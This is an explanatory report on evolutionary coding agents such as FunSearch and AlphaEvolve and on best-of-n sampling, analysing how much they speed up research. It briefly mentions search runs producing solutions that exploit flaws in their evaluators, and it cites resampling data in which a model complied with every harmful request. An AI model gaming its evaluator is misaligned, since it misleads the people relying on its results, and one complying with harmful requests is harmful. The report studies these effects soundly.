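# Evolutionary coding agents and parallel AI-scientist systems since 2023: how far they speed up research

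## How systems that propose and test many candidates work

A large language model is an AI that writes text and computer code on request. Since late 2023, researchers have built systems that ask such a model for many possible solutions to one problem and test each of them automatically. Each proposed solution is called a candidate, and it may be a program, a mathematical construction, an experiment or a whole research paper. Language models make many mistakes, but most of them do little harm here, because a candidate that fails its test wastes only the time it took to write and run. Many tests can also run at once on different machines. This has raised the hope that research which now takes months could take days. The actual speedup depends on how much of a project's time goes to the steps these systems handle.

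### The loop

Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) described the basic cycle in *FunSearch*, their announcement of an early system of this kind built at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The user writes a procedure that scores programs, called the evaluator, and a seed program, which may be crude. The system picks some programs from its pool, shows them to the model and asks for a better one. It then runs and scores whatever the model writes. The best programs go back into the pool, where the model may see them in a later round. The evaluator makes the model usable even though its proposals are unreliable.

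AlphaEvolve, the laboratory's successor to FunSearch, has the same core. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print it as six lines of pseudocode:

1. Draw a parent program, and a few others as inspiration, from a database.
2. Build a prompt (the text the model receives) from them.
3. Have the model write an edit.
4. Apply the edit to the parent to get a child program.
5. Run the evaluator on the child.
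6. Store the child with its score.

Those lines don't refer to any particular problem. Information about the problem comes from the model's training and from the user, who supplies a description in ordinary language, a starting program and the evaluator.

### Twenty-six circles in a square

A standard exercise for these systems has become placing 26 circles, which may differ in size, in a unit square so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The prompt in *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, gives the rules as inequalities. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r must satisfy r ≤ x ≤ 1 − r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 − r, and the distance between the centres of any two circles must be at least the sum of their radii. For 26 circles, a computer can make the 104 comparisons with the walls and 325 between pairs in a fraction of a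 second.

Consider the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple first solution, which needs no AI, is to fill the square with five rows of five circles of radius 0.1 and put the 26th circle, with a radius of about 0.041, in a gap between four neighbours. The sum is then 2.541. Suppose the system starts with a program that draws this packing. The model reads the program and its score and proposes a change, such as staggering the rows as 5-5-6-5-5 and letting the radii vary. The evaluator runs the new program, checks that the circles lie inside the square without overlapping, and adds up the radii. It rejects an invalid packing whatever its sum. If the packing is valid and the sum is higher, the program enters the pool and the next round can build on it. The best program in *Escher-Loop* (2026) starts from a 5-5-6-5-5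 grid and reaches 2.6352.

There is little room to improve on the best results. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.635, as Novikov and colleagues report. Later systems also had an easier start. The prompt in *Helix* (2026) gives the model 2.635 as a target and advises it that hexagonal patterns pack densely, that the edges of the square disrupt them and that circles of different sizes help. Reaching 2.635 with that prompt is less impressive than reaching it before anyone had shown it was possible.

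*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) gives the best round-by-round record of a real run. Sander used a script of about 400 lines, a home PC and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 to work on twelve versions of the puzzle at once: 26 circles, 32 circles, and ten sizes between 101 and 114. In each round, the model received the best program so far, a table of scores and the last twelve ideas with their outcomes, and had to return one idea and one complete new program. A separate checker, which shared no code with the programs, then verified the packings with zero tolerance. A checker that allowed tiny overlaps would be open to an evaluator exploit, in which a candidate scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the task.

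The seed scored a total of 59.39 over the twelve puzzles. In round 1 the model replaced fresh random starts with repeated small disturbances of the best packing, and the total rose to 59.49. Round 3 produced no code. In round 4 the model started from hexagonal lattices, which raised the total to 59.90, and round 5 reached 59.96. The next nine rounds added a total of 0.02, and the loop rejected five of the nine programs. The run took about eight hours and cost $27.72, including $22.76 for the last nine rounds.

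Sander's run beat the public records for all ten of the larger sizes. For 26 and 32 circles, it equalled the old records or missed them by less than a millionth. But the seed program had already beaten all ten records before the model changed it, presumably because few people had worked hard on those sizes. About 2.0 of the total gain of 2.6 over the old records came from the seed, and the remaining 0.6 or so came from the loop.

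### Three families

The simplest way to use many candidates is best-of-n, which makes n separate attempts at a task and keeps the one that scores best. For the circles, that means asking the model for a thousand packing programs from the same prompt and keeping the one with the largest sum. The attempts don't build on each other (this is independent sampling), so all thousand can run at once. The scorer, which may be a set of software tests, a proof checker or a person, only has to pick the winner at the end.

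In an evolutionary coding agent, a model repeatedly rewrites the better-scoring programs from a stored population, and evaluator code gives each new program a numerical score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use on a large set of mathematical problems, divides such a system into a generator, which produces variations and can run on several processors in parallel, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides. Sander's script is about the simplest possible version of such an agent, because it keeps only the best program, while AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs.

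AI-scientist pipelines take on more of the research process. A review by Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, describes systems that read the literature, form hypotheses, plan and run experiments, analyse the data, and use the results to decide what to do next. These systems reuse findings as well as code. Their scoring is weaker because no program can compute whether an idea is new or a paper's conclusion is right, even though an experiment may return a number. Another language model or a human reviewer has to judge.

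These designs overlap in practice. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, may produce one attempt in a best-of-n run and revise it a dozen times before submitting it. Much depends on the scaffold, the program around the model that controls what the model sees, which tools it has and what the system keeps.

### From FunSearch to the agent teams of 2026

- December 2023: Google DeepMind announces FunSearch, which evolves single short functions.
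- August 2024: the Tokyo company Sakana AI releases the AI Scientist, a pipeline that runs from idea to written paper. A second version follows in April 2025.
- May 2025: Google DeepMind (2025) announces AlphaEvolve, which evolves whole code files. A fast model supplies a broad stream of ideas and a stronger one supplies deeper suggestions.
- By November 2025: open-source systems on the same pattern include OpenEvolve, DeepEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* announcement reports a better circle packing than AlphaEvolve's.
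- March 2026: the chip maker NVIDIA presents AVO. In AlphaEvolve the model writes each edit in one go; in AVO, as course notes from the University of Virginia explain, a full agent makes each change and can read documentation, run tests and repair its own errors before it submits anything.
- July 2026: Google opens AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers and charges by the size of the task and the length of the search, according to 钟 (2026), in *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线，提供"进化式代码优化即服务"*.
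- November 2026: Google adds a command named /teamwork to Antigravity, its programming environment. Several agents try solutions in parallel, and automatic checkers decide which ones work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, lists test suites, simulators and the proof checker Lean 4 among them. Ten days later Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, report on agent teams that improve algorithms for quantum computers.

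Over these three years, a single candidate grew from a function of about ten or twenty lines to the work of a team of agents. People have stayed involved. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* describes all of its results as collaborations with human experts.

### What it means to compress research

Compressing research means reaching the same result in less wall-clock time, which is the time from start to finish, or with less total computation, which is the sum of the work all the machines do. A hundred one-hour experiments take a hundred hours on one machine and one hour on a hundred machines, but the total computation is the same and the cost is roughly the same. Adding machines saves this time only if no experiment needs another's result. If each experiment builds on the one before, a hundred machines also take a hundred hours, because ninety-nine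 of them are idle at any moment.

The width of a search is the number of candidates or runs under way at the same time. Its depth is the number of successive improvements, each of which needs the result of the one before. Adding machines increases the width, but it makes a deep search faster only where a single step can be split among them.

Novikov and colleagues designed AlphaEvolve to test as many ideas as possible within a budget, and gave less weight to the speed of any one computation. They consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate, but warn that slow tests limit how many changes can follow one another. One of their results, a method for multiplying matrices, needed 15 successive changes to the program. If each of those changes needed a 100-hour test, the 15 tests would take about two months on one machine. Splitting each test evenly across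 100 machines would cut the total to 15 hours. If each machine tested a different candidate instead, 15 successive tests would still take about two months.

A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and it sets the shortest time the project can take. Suppose a group needs two weeks to build an evaluator, one week to run a search and three weeks to check the result, while a colleague spends a week reading related work. The project takes six weeks. Cutting the search to an hour would save almost a week, but making the reading instant would save no time because it isn't on the critical path.

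Amdahl's law, after a 1967 argument by the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, turns this into a formula. Let s be the share of the original time that some tool accelerates, and k how many times faster that share becomes. If the project used to take 1 unit of time, it now takes (1 − s) for the untouched part plus s/k for the rest, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

With s = 0.5, even an infinite k leaves half the original time, so making half the work instantaneous only doubles the pace.

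| Share accelerated (s) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Sander's run tested each program on twelve puzzles, six at a time, with a limit of two minutes per puzzle, so testing one program took at most four minutes. The run tested fourteen programs, including the seed, so testing took at most 56 minutes of the roughly eight hours. Even instant testing would have made the run at most 1.13 times as fast. The model presumably spent most of the remaining seven hours writing programs one after another.

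The share of work that these systems don't speed up can be far larger outside the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, found that experts put significant effort over many months into working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. Guo and colleagues likewise expect people to keep framing problems and judging results. Research still has to wait for this work, however fast the search becomes.

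In a standard reply to Amdahl, the computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that holding the problem fixed is misleading, because people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems. Similarly, a group that can test ten thousand candidates overnight may well spend the same month on a project as before and get a better answer. That is a real gain, but the project takes just as long, and counting discoveries doesn't show whether research got faster or its answers got better.

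### What different kinds of evidence can show

Probability theory gives the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, provided the attempts are independent and the evaluator recognises a success. Whether real attempts meet those conditions has to be measured. Anyone can check a reported discovery such as a packing of 26 circles, but the result alone doesn't show how many runs failed, how much the experts contributed or whether a cheaper method would have done as well. Without the log of what the seed did alone, Sander's ten records would seem to be the loop's achievement.

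Controlled comparisons address that gap by testing two methods with the same model and budget. They tend to use tasks with fast, exact evaluators, so their results may not carry over to work without such evaluators. Run logs show when improvements came and when they stopped, but not what a different design would have done at that point.

Papers have no evaluator, so the usual evidence is peer review. Reviewers mostly judge the text and seldom repeat the experiments, so acceptance reflects a venue's standards as much as the truth of the finding. Research tests compare agents with human experts on a defined task under a time limit, which gives the most direct measure of speed. But they leave out the time researchers ordinarily spend choosing the question and deciding what counts as an answer.

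Evidence from use inside companies is the only kind that covers entire projects, including meetings, queues for hardware and abandoned directions. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the companies mostly measure themselves, have no comparison group working without AI, and in several cases sell the systems they use.

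## Best-of-n: what probability predicts and what agent tests measured

Best-of-n is easy to set up and is a natural baseline for more elaborate searches. Its gains are fairly easy to predict because separate attempts follow simple laws of probability.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

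1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model solves the task in 3% of attempts (p = 0.03), it has a 26% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, about a 50% chance in 23, and a 95% chance in 100.

If each attempt takes an hour, one machine takes 33 hours on average to reach its first success, while a hundred machines have a 95% chance of finding one within the first hour. Running in parallel is much faster but uses more computation, because all hundred machines run for the full hour, while a single machine can stop as soon as it succeeds. The total is 100 machine-hours, compared with an average of about 33 for the single machine.

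For small p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts. That means 3,000 attempts at p = 0.001 and 30,000 at p = 0.0001. If the model can't solve the task at all, p is zero and no number of attempts helps.

### The best of n scores

Many tasks, such as the circle packings, give a score instead of a pass or a fail. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of n attempts is then μ + σ·a(n), where a(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column of the table applies this formula to a task on which single attempts average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10.

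| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Added by the last tenfold increase | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 60 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 75 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 92 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 99 |

Each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before because high scores in a bell curve become rare very quickly. About one draw in 10 is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, one in 100 is more than 2.33 above, one in 1,000 more than 3.09 and one in 10,000 more than 3.72. For large n, a(n) is roughly √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly. In the example, the last six or so points took 9,000 extra runs.

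Under this formula, raising the average attempt by one standard deviation improves the best result about as much as going from 10 attempts to 100. The gain from repetition is also proportional to σ, so a model whose runs all score about the same gains almost nothing from more attempts, even if its average score is high.

Real scores often have an upper limit, such as the score of the best possible packing of 26 circles. The formula overestimates scores near that limit because the bell curve has none.

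### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Both calculations assume that the evaluator is always right. Suppose instead that it accepts every correct candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones, and that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 would be correct, and the evaluator would accept all of them along with about 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the 1,099 accepted candidates would be correct.

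More sampling doesn't change that share. A million attempts produce about 1,000 real successes and 9,990 false ones, which is still 9%. In general, with a false-pass rate f, the real share of accepted candidates is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f),

and n doesn't appear in it. A system that stops at its first accepted candidate has a 91% chance of stopping at a wrong one, however many attempts it could have afforded.

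A better model or a stricter evaluator does change the share of accepted candidates that are real. If p rises to 0.01, the share is half. A second check that also lets through 1% of wrong candidates raises it from 9% to 91%, provided its errors are independent of the first check's. If both checks accept the same wrong candidates, the second adds nothing. This is a good reason to write a final checker separately from the search, as Sander did for the circle packings.

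Noisy scores cause a milder version of the problem, because the attempt with the highest measured score was usually also lucky. If the measurement error is as large as the real spread between attempts, the top scorer out of 100 has a true quality about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the attempt that is actually best is at 2.5.

### When attempts are not independent

The success formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same probability of success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this rules out methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, such as reflecting on failures or repairing code after seeing the error messages. It also rules out agents that read each other's notes. In all these cases the probability of success changes as the work goes on, so the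 formula's estimate may be too low or too high.

Separate runs can also fail for the same reason without communicating, such as an error in the task description or a required technique that the model never learned. Suppose a model solves 3% of tasks at the first attempt. If every task has p = 0.03, a hundred attempts at each should solve 95% of them. But if half the tasks have p = 0.06 and the other half have p = 0, the first-attempt average is still 3%, and a hundred attempts should solve only 50%. The formula applies to one task at a time, so using an average makes the forecast too optimistic when p varies between tasks.

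### Ten thousand attempts at mathematics and code

Real collections of tasks are very uneven. The classic experiment, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), used two sets of mathematical word problems, a set of formal proofs, a set of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bugs and requests from public software projects. It drew 10,000 independent answers per problem on the first four and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code.

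The study measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On the programming problems, the coverage of a very small model, Gemma-2B, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% with more attempts. But the Pythia models, which had probably seen little code in training, solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts.

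If every issue in SWE-bench Lite had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them. Five attempts actually solved 29.6%, and it took 250 to reach 56%, because the model could solve some issues almost every time and others almost never.

Repeated attempts with a cheap model could still be better value than one attempt with a more expensive model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. This comparison assumes that the benchmark's own tests are used to choose among the attempts, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests.

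On the word problems, extra attempts helped little without a better way to choose among the answers. These problems have no automatic checker, so Brown and colleagues tried picking the most common answer, picking the answer that a second model scored highest, and combining the two. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the harder set raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but raised the accuracy of the best method only from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts, that method chose a wrong answer for more than half of the problems even though a correct one was among the attempts.

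Automatic tests had faults too. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests could give different results on the same solution. In the programming set, 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. With hundreds of attempts, a candidate can pass an unreliable test by luck.

These scores are now out of date, since current models solve most problems of this kind on the first attempt. The gap between generating a correct answer and identifying it appears again in the newer agent tests.

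### Why the average improves so slowly

Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of coverage often follows a power law. After k attempts it is roughly a·k^(−b), where the constants a and b depend on the model and the test. When most problems are already solved, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the unsolved share by the same factor. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the unsolved share.

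That is puzzling, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem should fall far faster. At p = 0.03, it drops from 74% after 10 attempts to 5% after 100 and practically zero after 1,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual problems behave this way. They used Brown's data on 128 mathematical problems and separate data on 159 harmful requests, all of which other researchers had put to AI models many times.

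The average success rate rises slowly because the problems vary in difficulty. After n attempts, a model has probably solved the problems whose p is well above 1/n and few of those whose p is well below it. Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds a group of problems whose p is about ten times lower. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the number of problems with success probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. As expected, the power law failed for Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts. There were no very hard cases, so the success rate rose faster than a power law.

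Research problems that people have failed to solve probably have a very small p. A group deciding whether to pay for 10,000 runs needs to know how many of its problems have a success rate of one in a thousand and how many have one in a million. These are hard to tell apart with a small trial. If 250 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1.2%.

Kazdan and colleagues tried to improve such forecasts. The usual method fits a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales, to the results of a small trial and extends it. They found that this often predicts success rates above 100%. The fitted points come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and a power law may not hold at small numbers of attempts. Their alternative estimates the whole spread of success rates across problems and puts more of the trial attempts into the problems with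 the fewest successes. Its forecasts came closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. But 10,000 attempts can't measure success rates below about one in 10,000, so the method is untested in the range where the hardest problems may lie.

### Weak tests put a limit on sampling

An experiment also supports the arithmetic of false passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two collections of short programming tasks whose original tests were thin. Other researchers had later written much fuller tests for both collections. The original tests served as the evaluator, and the fuller ones showed which accepted programs were correct.

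One task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One program converted every number to a whole number. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the fuller ones.

Weaker models produced such false passes more often than stronger ones. False passes limit the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct and a strong model's first attempt is correct 85% of the time, more attempts won't let the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

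They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

These results are consistent with the calculation above, in which the share of false passes for a single task stays the same however many attempts there are. Across a mix of easy and hard tasks, the share rises because the model solves the easy ones within a few attempts. The later attempts all go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

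The size of the effect depends on the tests. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, so this ceiling doesn't apply when sampling against it. Many research evaluators are closer to the thin tests, and some real runs have produced solutions that exploit the evaluator.

### Repeated attempts at machine-learning competitions

The experiments described so far used short tasks. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on work closer to research. It used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. An agent gets the data, a description and up to 24 hours on one machine, and submits its predictions. The benchmark compares the agent's score with the human leaderboard and awards bronze, silver or gold medals by roughly Kaggle's rules.

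The best agent in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold that tries and refines many solutions within each run. It won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six. Here too the gains were far smaller than they would have been if all competitions were equally difficult, in which case o1-preview would have reached 77% and GPT-4o 42%.

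A competition counts as won in these figures if any attempt earned a medal on the hidden test data. An agent in real use must choose which attempt to submit without seeing those data, so 34.1% is an upper limit on its success rate with eight attempts. Even within a single run, AIDE sometimes replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured this loss on a selection of the MLE-bench competitions. Their agent, which used the open model GLM 5.2, had 24 hours to make separate attempts of up to six hours each. The attempt that looked best in the agent's own checks ranked 6.8 percentile points lower on the human leaderboard than the attempt that was actually best. This was the largest gap among the search methods they compared, though no method was clearly better than the others overall.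 The gap was 1.9 points when a single session ran for the whole 24 hours. Brilliantov and colleagues think this is because a single session checks all its solutions in the same way, which makes their scores easier to compare.

They also ran three such sessions side by side on one machine. The best solution found rose from the 69.3rd to the 71.8th percentile, but the submitted solution rose only from 66.5 to 67.8, and the share of medals fell from 55.7% to 52.4%. All these differences are within the margin of error. Because the three sessions shared one processor, the test measured the effect of splitting a fixed machine three ways, and three separate machines might have done better.

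Single agents have improved a lot since 2024. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of the 75 competitions, with 48 hours for each. Its table of other systems lists 70.2% for ScienceFlow and 65.3% for MLEvolve, among the best results with 24 hours or less. The systems used different models and hardware, so the table doesn't show which design is best.

Repetition mattered less as the agents improved. In 2024, a few more attempts roughly doubled the score. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), at least one of three runs won a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%). If the 70.2% average describes the same runs, the two extra attempts added less than two percentage points. ScienceFlow apparently wins most of its medals on every run and has a near-zero chance in the other 21 competitions, so more runs of the same system would probably add few medals.

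Small differences on this test mean little. OpenAI asks for at least three runs per competition in its *MLE-bench* guidelines, which is still few. *MLE-World* (2026) used a smaller set of competitions with three runs each, and a single run could change an agent's share of gold medals by two percentage points. Medal counts also don't show near misses. In one competition, 150 teams had a perfect score of 1.0, so an agent that scored 0.99996 got no medal.

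The comparison with people is encouraging about speed, but rough. Chan and colleagues note that human contestants often have weeks or months, while the agents had a day. But the agents could use techniques that didn't exist when some of the competitions ran, and their day didn't include choosing the problem, cleaning the data or setting the scoring rule.

### Many short runs against human experts

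METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared agents with people under the same time limits in RE-Bench, a test published in November 2024. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of such tests, describes RE-Bench's design. In each of the seven machine-learning research tasks, the goal is to reduce either error or running time. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts and set the scores so that the starting code earned 0 and a strong reference solution earned 1.

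The agents did best when METR divided their time into many short runs, some only half an hour long, and kept the best result. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

The 32 hours are total working time, and the human figure also comes from a kind of best-of-n, because it combines attempts by different people. Four experts working in parallel need eight hours, while an agent that makes 64 half-hour runs on 64 machines needs half an hour. So the agents of 2024 could deliver a decent answer much sooner, although the experts' answer was better. Additional short runs improved the agents' best result less and less, while the experts kept building on what they had learned in the first hours.

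Best-of-n still flattens with newer models, which are far stronger than the 2024 models behind the eight-hour crossing point. Wang and colleagues ran about 100 separate agents on each of 12 tasks, including fast code for graphics processors, a formal proof and a structural design problem. Each agent used the open model Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours. Depending on the task, the best of 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that the best of 100 did, and the best of 50 achieved 81% to 100%. The bell-curve formula gives 74% and 90%, near the middle of those ranges.

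A stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, also gained little from further runs because its scores, though high in single runs, varied little from one run to the next. This fits the formula, in which a small σ means a small gain.

Run length is a separate choice. On one of the 12 tasks, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, so two 6-hour agents did better than one 12-hour agent. But runs can be too short. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), where a language model writes and improves control programs, runs of 10 to 20 rounds made the best use of a fixed budget. Single-round attempts fell clearly behind as the budget grew, and 30-round runs wasted effort.

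*SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that program robots, recommends several full-length runs over splitting one run's budget among short runs. Keeping the best of three full-length runs added 17 points on one robotics test and 5 on another, at three times the cost. On the first test, picking the run by the agent's own validation score still added 15 points, only 2 fewer than picking the actual best. The best run length seems to depend on how soon a run stops improving, which a few trial runs can measure.

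Wang and colleagues also put agents into teams of ten that shared notes on a common forum, and kept the best team's result. Ten such teams beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the formal proof, the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. Sharing notes raised the average result enough to outweigh having only 10 results to choose from instead of 100. But a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where both were tested. Its members tended to copy one another and settle on one approach, and a single team offers no other results to choose from. Each task had only 10 or 11 teams, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

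## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: their methods and mathematical results

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve show the model their better programs again so that later attempts can improve on earlier ones, whereas best-of-n only keeps the best attempt. Most of the two systems' published discoveries are in mathematics, where a short program can often check a result exactly.

### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tested FunSearch mainly on the cap set problem. The problem concerns lists of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. The goal is to find the largest possible cap set, which is a collection of lists that contains no line.

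With n = 2 there are nine lists, and the largest cap set has four. The card game Set is the case n = 4, where at most 20 of the 81 cards can lie on the table without a valid set among them. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, so checking every possible collection is impractical.

FunSearch doesn't ask the model for a cap set. The user writes a skeleton, a fixed program that starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the list with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. Every result is therefore a valid cap set, and the priorities determine its size. The first version of the function can simply give every list the same priority. From there, FunSearch repeats these steps:

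1. Choose one of several separate populations of programs, called islands, at random.
2. Choose two programs from that island, favouring high scores and short code.
3. Put them in the prompt in order of score, named "priority_v0" and "priority_v1", followed by the first line of an empty function named "priority_v2".
4. Have the model, which was trained to complete code, write the missing function.
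5. Run the new function in the skeleton and score it by the size of the cap set.
6. Discard it if it crashes or runs too long, and otherwise store it on the same island.

Showing the model two programs worked better than showing it one, and showing more than two brought little further gain. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model can detect patterns that good programs share and extend them.

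FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations, called islands, because a single population can fill up with variants of a mediocre program that small changes no longer improve. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on all test inputs. The probability of picking a group with score s is proportional to exp(s/T), where T is called the temperature. If two groups' scores differ by two points, the better group is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at T = 2 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 1. The temperature falls as the island fills up, then jumps back to its starting value. The search therefore alternates between trying many kinds of program and concentrating on the best ones.

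The steps run in parallel, typically with 15 copies of the model writing programs and 150 processors testing them. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) estimates that, with 160 evaluators, a run of two million programs takes two days and costs $800 to $1,400. A single evaluator would need up to 320 days for the same tests.

### Four record runs in 140

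The largest known cap set for n = 8 had 496 lists until FunSearch found one with 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran this search 140 times, and only four runs reached 512.

That is a success rate of 2.9% per run. The runs were separate copies of one search on one problem, so the formula for independent attempts fits well. Ten runs would have a 25% chance of finding the record at least once, 24 runs about an even chance, and 103 runs a 95% chance. Four successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 7%, so a 95% chance could take anywhere from about 40 to 380 runs.

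Running many searches at once saves a lot of time here. Suppose each run takes two days and costs about $1,000, roughly the estimate for the two-million-program run on a related problem. Done one after another, it would take 35 runs on average to reach the record, which is 70 days and $35,000. A hundred runs at once would have a 94% chance of reaching it within two days, for $100,000. But adding more simultaneous runs would not shorten any single run, because its later programs build on earlier ones.

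FunSearch's success rate depends heavily on the problem. It also looked for admissible sets, which mathematicians use to combine small cap sets into very large ones and study how fast cap sets grow. The capacity measures this growth. It is the upper limit of c(n)^(1/n) as n grows, where c(n) is the size of the largest cap set for lists of n digits. All 15 runs on admissible sets improved the best known lower bound on the capacity.

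The first improvement raised the lower bound only from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it divided the 12 positions into four groups of three and treated the positions within each group alike. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made much larger cases manageable and raised the bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total gain came after people had read the program and redirected the search. The best upper bound is 2.756, which leaves a wide range for the true value.

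Fewer than 1% of the complete admissible sets of that size have this symmetry, yet all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one. Symmetric objects have short descriptions, so a search through short programs tends to find them first. This helps when the best solutions are regular, but it probably makes them harder to find when they aren't.

### A better rule for packing bins

FunSearch also produced a rule for online bin packing. In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. The table gives the number of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum.

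| Test set | First fit (first bin with room) | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (more items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The new rules put an item in the fullest possible bin only if it fits very tightly. Otherwise they put it in a bin that will have more room left, which avoids small gaps that no later item can fill. FunSearch tested the rules only on small cases during the search, but they did even better on large ones. All ten repeated runs on the Weibull data beat both standard rules.

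Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), he argued that FunSearch was not an especially promising way to use AI in mathematics and that its mathematical contribution was not unusually great. The small gain in the capacity bound supports his view of the contribution. His doubt about the method's promise was a forecast, and AlphaEvolve has since applied the same basic method to far more problems.

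### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function | a whole file |
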